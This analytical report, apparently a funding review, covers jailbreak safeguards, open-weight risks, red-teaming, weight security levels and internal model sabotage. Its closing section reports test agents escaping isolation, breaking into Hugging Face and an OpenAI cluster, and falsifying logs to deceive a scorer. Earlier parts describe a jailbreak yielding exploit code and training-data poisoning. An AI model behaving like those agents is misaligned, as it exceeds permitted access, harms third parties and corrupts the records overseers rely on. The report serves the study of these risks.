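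More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money developers put into them. Competition to build more capable models therefore won't solve this problem unless developers also decide to spend money on safeguards.

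### The safeguards of 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was spending heavily on protection against cyberattacks. It judged that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers risky.

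OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI switched off the production safeguards for its jailbreak tests, so the results measure only the resistance trained into the model. In production, an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI generated the fixed prompts with AI attackers instructed to jailbreak GPT models, which put the older models at a disadvantage. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just memorised the right refusals.

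A separate test used attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt, which is a fairer measure of protection against someone who keeps trying. Astra also improved on earlier models on this test. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model so far.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

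Anthropic also restricts access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Selling two versions lets Anthropic offer dangerous capabilities to defenders without offering them to everyone, but the safety of the public version depends on how well it resists jailbreaks.

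### What one jailbreak cost Anthropic

An earlier version, Fable 5, shows how much a jailbreak can harm a developer even when nobody has suffered an attack. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

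The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also cites reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports Anthropic's defence that the jailbreak was fairly simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could provide the same help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the government's response to it was disproportionate.

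The threat of losing a product for weeks gives developers a strong private reason to prevent jailbreaks, even if other people would suffer most of the damage. But if other models did offer the same help, the order punished the developer whose jailbreak the government had noticed, not necessarily the one with the weakest safeguards. Developers who fear such an order have reason to discourage outsiders from looking for jailbreaks, as well as to fix them.

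Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a new classifier and worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared framework for jailbreaks, according to the Miami Herald (2026). OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. Shared ratings could help governments tell a universal jailbreak from a trick that gets a few answers already available elsewhere.

### Models without lasting safeguards

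Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can run and change the model. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains why most safeguards then fail. The developer can no longer monitor requests, restrict access or fix a weakness after release. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals with further training, which AISI found in tests to be cheap.

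Developers of open-weight models earn nothing directly when people run free copies on their own computers, and they cannot charge much for a safeguard that users can delete. They therefore have little commercial reason to fund research into safeguards that would survive attempts to remove them, although that research could protect many people. One possible approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI saw early evidence that this can work but considered it unclear how precise and effective it would be in practice.

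Philanthropic and public funders have put some money into this gap. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call accepted research on removing dangerous knowledge only if the method could withstand an attacker who had the weights. AISI lists the misuse of open-weight models among its research challenges. It also runs a Challenge Fund that offers academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. In *Grants*, AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

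Open-weight models also limit what the filters at Anthropic and OpenAI can achieve. AISI cites external data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a dangerous skill that first appears in a guarded model may be available without safeguards within a year. The filters would still provide what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a delay whose value depends on whether software companies use it to repair flaws and governments use it to prepare for new biological threats.

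### Developers who spend less

Developers that keep their weights private don't all protect their models equally well. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. An attacker can choose the easiest target. If four of five equally capable models each take 100 hours to jailbreak and the fifth takes ten minutes, the attacker needs only ten minutes, even if the developers of the other four spend more on protection.

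Effort also seems uneven across companies in measuring how much a model helps people plan a biological weapon. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (summer 2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for experiments that measure this. It listed one for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

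Such trials measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, not how hard it is to jailbreak. The developers without such a trial may have tested for the danger in other ways, or started since. But a company that hasn't measured the danger has a weaker basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

A customer has little reason to punish a careless developer. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts loses nothing if the same model would help a stranger make a toxin, and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Regulation could make careless developers spend more on safeguards, and a philanthropist could pay for public tests that identify those developers.

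### Who pays the testers

Chaver left red-teaming off her list of priorities because she considered it relatively well-resourced. The developers' large bounty programmes, OpenAI's automated attackers and AISI's tests of more than 30 systems support that judgment.

Much of the money for jailbreak testing and red-teaming comes from the companies whose models are being tested. Anthropic paid for its bounty programmes, run with help from the security company HackerOne. In late 2025, OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations to test its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. A company that pays for a test can usually choose the tester, the version of the model and which results to publish.

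Paid testing can produce candid results. A bounty rewards people for breaking the system, so they have no reason to go easy on it, and Cunningham and colleagues reported several failures of Anthropic's own classifiers. The greater problem is that a developer with weak safeguards can decline to pay for a demanding test, and the public then has no result to compare with those of other developers.

The British government funds AISI, so AISI does not depend on the companies it tests for income. It still works with the leading developers to test their safeguards, and they fix weaknesses it finds. Its trends report does not name the two systems in its ten-minute and seven-hour tests, and AISI did not intend the report as a comparison of developers. Withholding the names may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it means customers and legislators cannot tell which system was jailbroken in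 ten minutes.

Chaver's description is therefore right about the total effort but too generous about independent tests that name the developers, because she counted people without separating out those paid by the tested companies. An organisation that wanted to publish such comparisons would need funding from someone other than the developers. The weaker developers would have no reason to pay for a bad result, and the stronger ones could not pay without compromising the organisation's independence. It would also need permission to attack the models, since developers can close the accounts of people who try to jailbreak them.

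### Whether finding jailbreaks does any lasting good

Developers often respond to a jailbreak by training the model to refuse similar requests. Open Philanthropy warned that this training generalises poorly to new attacks and makes models less capable, and that searching for every input that breaks the rules may eventually become infeasible. On this view, paying people to find individual jailbreaks has little lasting value, whether the money comes from a company or a foundation.

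The history of Anthropic's classifiers partly supports this. Attackers found weaknesses in the 2025 design, the researchers rebuilt it to fix them, and experts then broke one of the new versions. But the researchers also learned from each weakness and changed how the system reads a conversation, which can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Even an ordinary patch forces attackers to find something new, which in AISI's comparison raised the time needed from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

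The better reply is that searching for jailbreaks measures how hard a system is to break. Nobody would know that one system takes 40 times as much effort to break as another unless experts had tried to break both. Similarly, Open Philanthropy made jailbreaks a favourite topic because it wanted to know how well developers instil rules in their models. It preferred research on competent, goal-directed violations of those rules.

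Red-teaming shows different things depending on what the tester attacks. If Anthropic's classifier stops a request before the model answers, the test shows that the whole system is safer, but not whether the model would have obeyed its rules. OpenAI's tests without production safeguards come closer to showing that. Whether the model obeys its rules matters more if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without its filters.

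A company can use a private test to improve its product, but other developers and the public learn from it only if the company publishes the result. Funders of red-teaming should therefore care more about whether a project will produce a measurement that others can see and repeat than about how many jailbreaks it will find.

### What was left for funders

The leading developers did pay to protect third parties, contrary to the simplest argument about externalities. They had made voluntary commitments, they wanted to sell powerful models widely, and since June 2026 they have known that a jailbreak can take a product off the market. These motives are all strongest for companies with the most capable models and the most to lose.

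AI companies' safeguards can delay most novices who want help with biological weapons. They seem less effective against experts and against cyberattacks, where legitimate and harmful requests overlap heavily. A grant for another classifier at one of these companies would probably add little, because the company would build it anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI can't prevent catastrophic misuse by securing only their own models, because an attacker can use an open-weight model or one from a careless developer. Neither company gains much by fixing its competitors' safeguards. Grants for protections that keep working after a developer releases a model's weights, and for independent tests that identify developers with weaker safeguards, would be much more likely to fund work that nobody else would do.

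## Theft of model weights by states

A spy who copies a private model's weights can remove its safeguards, much as anyone can with an open-weight model. In an early 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A private developer may have withheld its model because it thought the model too dangerous to release.

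Chaver recommended work on preventing states from stealing model weights because she judged the problem important and neglected. Companies have paid for some protection against criminals and dishonest employees, but there is little sign that any has bought protection against a determined state.

### What a thief gains

Training a leading model costs far more than running a stolen one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens for under $5,000. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

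RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize the model's architecture.

The thief's character also matters to funders concerned with safety, because plans for handling dangerous models generally rely on a cautious developer. Ladish argues that an organisation willing to steal a model is less likely to be cautious. It might skip monitoring, or use the model to build a stronger one as fast as it can.

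### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, then defined a security level to match each category.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
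|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, or capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | States that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
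| SL5 | The few operations to which such states give top priority | The most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is already demanding, because it has to protect against an employee with a valid password. The next table compares SL3 with SL5, including the measures SL5 inherits from SL4.

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Separate machines for the weights | Physical limits on how fast data can leave; mathematical verification of key components |
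| Software | Access only through an interface that makes copying difficult | A completely isolated network, with software written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats; several people must approve sensitive actions | Supervision of everyone with access; occasional integrity tests; protection for people who handle sensitive material |
| Buildings | Locked or guarded data centres, with regular searches for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, rigorous device inspections and defences against leaked signals |
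| Independent layers of security | 2 | 8 |

The physical limit on how fast data can leave, which RAND introduces at SL4, relies on the weights being large. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, the copy would take 93 days, during which somebody may notice. The slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token. Some of RAND's experts considered the limit extremely useful and cheap, but others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

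The number of layers matters because each may fail. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, he has a 9% chance of getting through two and about a 1 in 15,000 chance (0.3⁸) of getting through eight. Real layers are rarely so independent, because one bribed administrator may control several of them.

States also know methods that defenders have never heard of, and a developer that wants to stop such states has to protect itself against those methods too. Lahav and Nevo give the example of an eavesdropper working out what electronic equipment is processing from the radiation it emits. Most people first learned of this in 1985, when the researcher Van Eck published it, but several states had used it since the Second World War.

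RAND's experts disagreed far more about the higher security levels than about the lower ones. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The draft standard for SL5

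The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has tried to turn RAND's highest security level into instructions that a company could follow. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's existing infrastructure. The draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead.

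Developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Machines on this network that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and would run only code the developer had tested and signed. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted disks. That could make training one model in several buildings impractical, since the machines in each building need frequent updates from the others. The draft suggests exchanging updates once a day on disks, but calls this speculative.

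The chips are harder to secure. Ideally, a chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself and could block access from the computer it is plugged into, so an attacker who took over that computer would get nothing useful. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but part of their security depends on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. Chip makers need years to add security features, so a developer that waits until it needs them won't get them in time.

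The draft's rules for buildings come from those that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where people handle classified information. Entrances have double doors to stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee, and shielding keeps signals from leaking out. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs. The task force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough, because governments have legal powers and information that companies lack.

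Isolating a network also doesn't protect it from data that its owner brings in. Training data could contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model. The draft requires developers to hold incoming data in a separate area for automated and human checks, but states that no known detection method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Research on prompt injection, which some funders gave low priority, might therefore help with the problem they preferred to fund.

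The isolated network covers development, training and the company's own use of its models. A company selling access to a model has to serve customers over the internet, and RAND thought developers would need new technology to do this at SL5. A company could protect an unreleased model from states and then lose much of that protection when it launched the model.

### Nevo's argument that companies will spend too little

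Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, expects companies to spend less on security than would be best for society, and gives two main reasons in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

The first is an externality, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI model for use in a future war. The backdoor does not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

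Theft may hurt a company more than the tampering in this example. If the state passes the weights to a domestic firm that sells a cheaper copy, the company loses customers. But if the state secretly uses the model to break into power stations or design weapons, the company may lose nothing and never learn of the theft. The premise is therefore strongest for the thefts that a safety funder fears most.

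The second reason is competition. A company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't will have less money for research and may work more slowly. Ladish's rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If two rivals each had $9 billion and only one paid for SL5, it would have $6 billion left for everything else. If both had to pay, neither would fall behind the other, though both might fall behind a foreign competitor that didn't.

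Competition also gives a company a reason to protect its lead, since a theft could give that lead to a rival. But a foreign firm that gets a stolen model competes with every company in the market, so the targeted company would pay the full cost of preventing the theft while its competitors shared the benefit.

Nevo supported the argument with the companies' promises. According to the essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those policies date from 2025 and don't show what the companies plan now. Even in 2025 they were imperfect evidence, because a company may do more than it publicly promises.

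Nevo wanted the US government to pay for what companies would not. Nevo proposed small secure data centres for testing, followed by full-scale, government-owned ones costing tens of billions of dollars. American intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter with the methods of a hostile state, including break-ins and unknown software flaws. The aim was to have the tools ready so that the country could secure a model quickly if it turned out to be strategically important, not to have companies adopt every measure at once. This weakens the objection about competition, because a company can prepare for SL5 without yet accepting its restrictions.

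### How far the commercial motive reaches

In their joint talk in early 2025, Lahav and Nevo also presented the opposing case. Lahav said that AI companies had a strong commercial reason to protect their intellectual property because it had become far more valuable. Investors were then discussing a valuation of $200 billion or $300 billion for OpenAI. Lahav runs a company that sells security services to AI developers, so he benefits if they agree. But Nevo also accepts in his essay that the companies have this motive, and denies only that it is strong enough.

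Companies did respond to this threat. In 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon.

Whether a company has the same motive to guard against states depends on the price of each further step in security. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose $10 billion if anyone stole its best model. Moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $150 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by criminals or insiders from 5% to 1%. This saves an expected $400 million a year, so the company does it. Moving on to SL5 costs $3 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by a state from 15% to 5%. The company stays at SL3 because the expected saving is only $1 billion a year.

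The company would pay for SL5 if it stood to lose more than $30 billion, which a fast-growing company might soon do. But if SL5 really takes a fixed share of a company's budget, its price grows with the company. If the potential loss and the price both tripled, SL5 would save the company $3 billion but cost $9 billion, so the company would still decline. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but that SL5 was very unlikely unless those incentives changed.

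One such change may be under way, as Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of leading models to come from research inside the company and less from customers. An isolated network is a serious handicap for a product that millions of people use over the internet, but less of one for a model that only its developer uses. If the model is also improving its successors, the developer loses more when a rival steals it. Both effects would make SL5 a better purchase.

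A strong motive to protect secrets doesn't guarantee success. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the US more than $50 billion. Chinese attackers stole many of its plans, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project.

### Who paid for the research and standards

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the 2024 study. RAND used gifts, grants and its own operating income for a later study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models.

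The SL5 Task Force is part of a non-profit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force's members but doesn't name its funders. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* lists the task force's director under its "AI for Security" heading for 2026, which suggests that this funder provides some support, though the amount is unknown. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the team is now building mock versions of an SL5 data centre.

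AI companies contributed staff time to the draft standard. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and several other Anthropic employees, with the caveat that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their time was valuable, since Chaver considers experienced security engineers the field's scarcest resource, but it cost the companies little compared with building what the draft describes.

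Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are devices or chip features that enforce rules about how people use AI chips. The aims included protecting model weights, enforcing export controls and checking compliance with international agreements. Longview wanted devices that limit how fast data can leave a machine, and contests in which attackers would try to defeat the devices. It also wanted tamper-resistant cases for existing Nvidia chips. A case might contain a fine electrical mesh that detects a cut and triggers erasure of the chip's secret keys.

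Longview reported that AI developers were increasingly interested in hardware security and were hiring for it, and it did not argue that companies would neglect the security of weights. It stepped in because it thought these mechanisms could reduce catastrophic risks, and some of the uses it had in mind have no obvious commercial buyer. For example, a developer might pay for a case that keeps thieves out, but it has little reason to pay for one that lets a foreign government check what its chips are doing.

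The US government has started to pay for standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the standards institute NIST published a draft analysis of security in AI data centres in summer 2026, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. The chip designer Qualcomm, the computer maker HPE and Amazon's cloud business also sent speakers. Companies that sell equipment to data centres have their own motive, because a standard may create demand for products that meet it.

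### What Irregular sells

Irregular, the company Lahav runs, is the clearest case of private investment. It was called Pattern Labs when it worked with RAND on the 2024 study. Irregular (2025) announced in September that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Calcalist reports that Sequoia first put in $30 million and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks. The total is at least eight times what Longview offered.

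But investors may not have been betting on the protection of weights. Irregular's announcement says it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to assess how advanced models behave under realistic threats. Calcalist describes the company's speciality as stress-testing models, for instance by seeing whether they can get past antivirus software or carry out an attack on their own. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that the company helps governments, including Britain's, examine models' hacking skills.

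Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* says that Irregular also protects models from cyberattacks. The company's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, contributed to the SL5 draft. Irregular reported annual revenue in the millions of dollars but did not divide it between testing and protection. Most descriptions of its business emphasise testing, so its success is good evidence that developers will pay for testing but weak evidence that they will pay for protection against theft by states.

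### How well protected the weights are

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart noted that companies did not publish their security levels. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. About 15 months earlier, Ladish had placed most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. The two estimates suggest slow progress, but both were informed guesses, and a company could have improved a lot since.

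The SL5 draft of March 2026 sets the goal that developers be able to reach SL5, the highest security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That goal suggests that no leading company had reached SL5 when the draft came out. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, without a special effort, AI would probably automate AI research before anyone reached SL5.

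Outsiders have had no finished standard for checking a company's claims. The SL5 document is a preliminary draft that leaves out many necessary measures, and NIST's publication was a first draft for public comment. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals unless the building handles classified work. It also noted that investigating an intrusion can mean leaving expensive machines idle. A company that had to stop 100,000 chips, each earning $2 an hour, would lose $4.8 million a day, which could make it reluctant to investigate an alarm.

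Inspections could replace some of the missing trust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI developers inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would focus on dangers that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from the laboratory. Competitors have the expertise to judge each other's defences, but a company would have to let its rivals' engineers examine those defences.

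Public reports are a poor guide to how many thefts have happened. RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited models from Meta and Mistral, and attributed neither leak to a state. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish expected that states had already stolen some weights by early 2024, but he gave no example.

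### Copying a model without its weights

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Lahav and Nevo mention that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025. The network isolation that protects weights does not prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the product as a paying customer would. RAND's measures against it include limits on how many questions one account may ask.

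Companies probably have a stronger commercial motive to prevent distillation than theft by a state. A distilled model may reach the market within months and take the developer's customers, while a spy agency can keep a stolen model secret. The likely defences against distillation also cost less than the new chips and buildings for defending against states. It would therefore make sense for companies to spend money on preventing distillation first. This remains a prediction, because OpenAI's accusation shows that it cared about distillation but not how much any company spends on either threat.

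A state might also steal the methods developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $25 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A stolen method can therefore lower the cost of every model a state trains later, whereas stolen weights lose value as methods improve.

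Such methods are harder to guard than weights because employees talk about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that loose conversation and bribed or planted employees were promising routes for every kind of attacker. Protection at the highest levels would restrict researchers' travel and divide a company into groups that couldn't freely discuss their work. Those restrictions would affect the company's work every day, so it has even less reason to adopt them on its own than to isolate its weights. A state with plenty of chips might then steal the methods instead of the weights, and a funder who paid only to protect weights would have left the methods exposed.

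### Whether companies left the problem unfunded

Companies have hired teams to secure their model weights, and chip makers sell features that provide part of what SL5 requires. A grant to help a rich developer reach SL3 would probably add little, because the threat from ordinary criminals and disloyal employees already gives the developer enough reason to pay for it.

For security between SL3 and SL5, the evidence supports the funders who treated the problem as neglected. Philanthropic money paid for RAND's definitions, a non-profit wrote the first standard, and governments are working on others. The largest private investment went to a company known mainly for testing models. Developers may have secret projects, since secrecy is part of the defence, but in 2026 the people best placed to know about them still described SL5 as years away.

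Chaver counted only 30 to 40 people working on the confidentiality of models, so a few million dollars for prototypes or attack contests could noticeably enlarge the field. That money could not pay for Nevo's secure data centres, which would cost more than a thousand times Longview's maximum funding. A developer that moved into one would also have to accept slower work. The grants will protect weights from states only if a government requires or pays for that protection, or if developers come to value their unreleased models enough to buy it themselves.

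## Sabotage by models inside the companies that build them

An AI developer's own models write code, run experiments and use internal passwords, so they already have access that a spy would have to break in to get. When Chaver drew up her shortlist, probably in January 2026, she called defence against rogue AI "highly unlikely to be worked on outside of the AI Safety community". By her estimates, at most 20 people were working on it. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their training to work on the problem, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

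### How a model resembles a disloyal employee

Companies worry about disloyal employees because employees already have access. A developer gives an engineer a password, permission to change code and long tasks with little supervision, and it now gives some AI agents much the same. An agent with that access could copy secret files, leave a vulnerability in a monitoring program or alter the results of a safety test. The developer can take the same precautions it would take with people, such as giving each agent only the access its task needs, requiring a second approval before risky changes and keeping records of what happened.

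Some of those precautions work because people differ. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would approve a harmful change to the code. If the company requires approval from two engineers picked at random, the chance that both would approve it is about one in a million. Two copies of the same model give much less protection, because whatever leads one copy to approve the change will probably lead the other to do the same.

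A company can also run more agents than it could employ people, so a risk that an employer would hardly notice in one person can lead to repeated harm. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, a developer that runs 50,000 tasks should expect it to happen five times.

Employers guard against sabotage by checking a recruit's past and relying on the fear of dismissal or prison. A new model has no past to check, and nobody knows whether a threat of punishment would deter it. Developers instead test their models before release, but Anthropic admits that its tests did not show how badly its models would behave in the incidents of 2026.

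Developers have some advantages over employers, though. They can record everything an agent does, read the reasoning it writes as it works, and rerun it from any point in a task with different evidence, which nobody can do with a suspected employee. The agents of 2026 were also less competent than the people they might replace. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes investigators who found the agents' judgement and reliability much worse than those of human researchers. That probably makes patient, well-hidden sabotage less likely and clumsy damage more likely.

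### Public money for alignment and control

The main public funder of research on this problem is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute opened to applicants on 30 July 2025. The UK government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, described it as a £15 million fund. The institute's *Our priority research areas* calls for research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The first goal, which researchers call control, is closer to guarding against a disloyal employee than the second, which they call alignment.

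Universities, startups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply to the fund until 10 September 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and 60 projects in eight countries had won support. The average was about £450,000 per project. Other contributors included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

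The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute later told applicants, in *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government pledged another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear from the pledge how much will go to research on misaligned models, because the institute also tests models for biological and cyber risks. techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists the £120 million within a package of more than £415 million for AI security, much of which is for biosecurity and ordinary cyber defence.

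The Alignment Project existed before Chaver made her prediction, and some of its money came from large technology companies. These facts only partly contradict her prediction, because her survey left out alignment training, which the Project also funds. The Project's backers also offered successful applicants investment from private funders to develop commercial products, so they thought some of the results might sell.

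### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests without the full safeguards it applies to released products, to find out what the models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the incident that followed.

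OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they used flaws in a shared internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Agents had first done this during training in May. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity late that month, but the staff who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the service and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

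At OpenAI's invitation, two employees of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behavior of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days, they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

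Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

The agents were trying to pass their test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. METR found that many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents worked out how to get the secret text by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve the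 agents' scores.

This is strong evidence that agents will knowingly exceed their instructions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. This behaviour is not evidence that they wanted to harm either company. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

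In a finding closer to what people fear from a disloyal employee, agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but a company's investigators rely on the same records.

METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the report points out every removal that was important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. That was the incident most like an insider attack, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

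### Incidents at other developers

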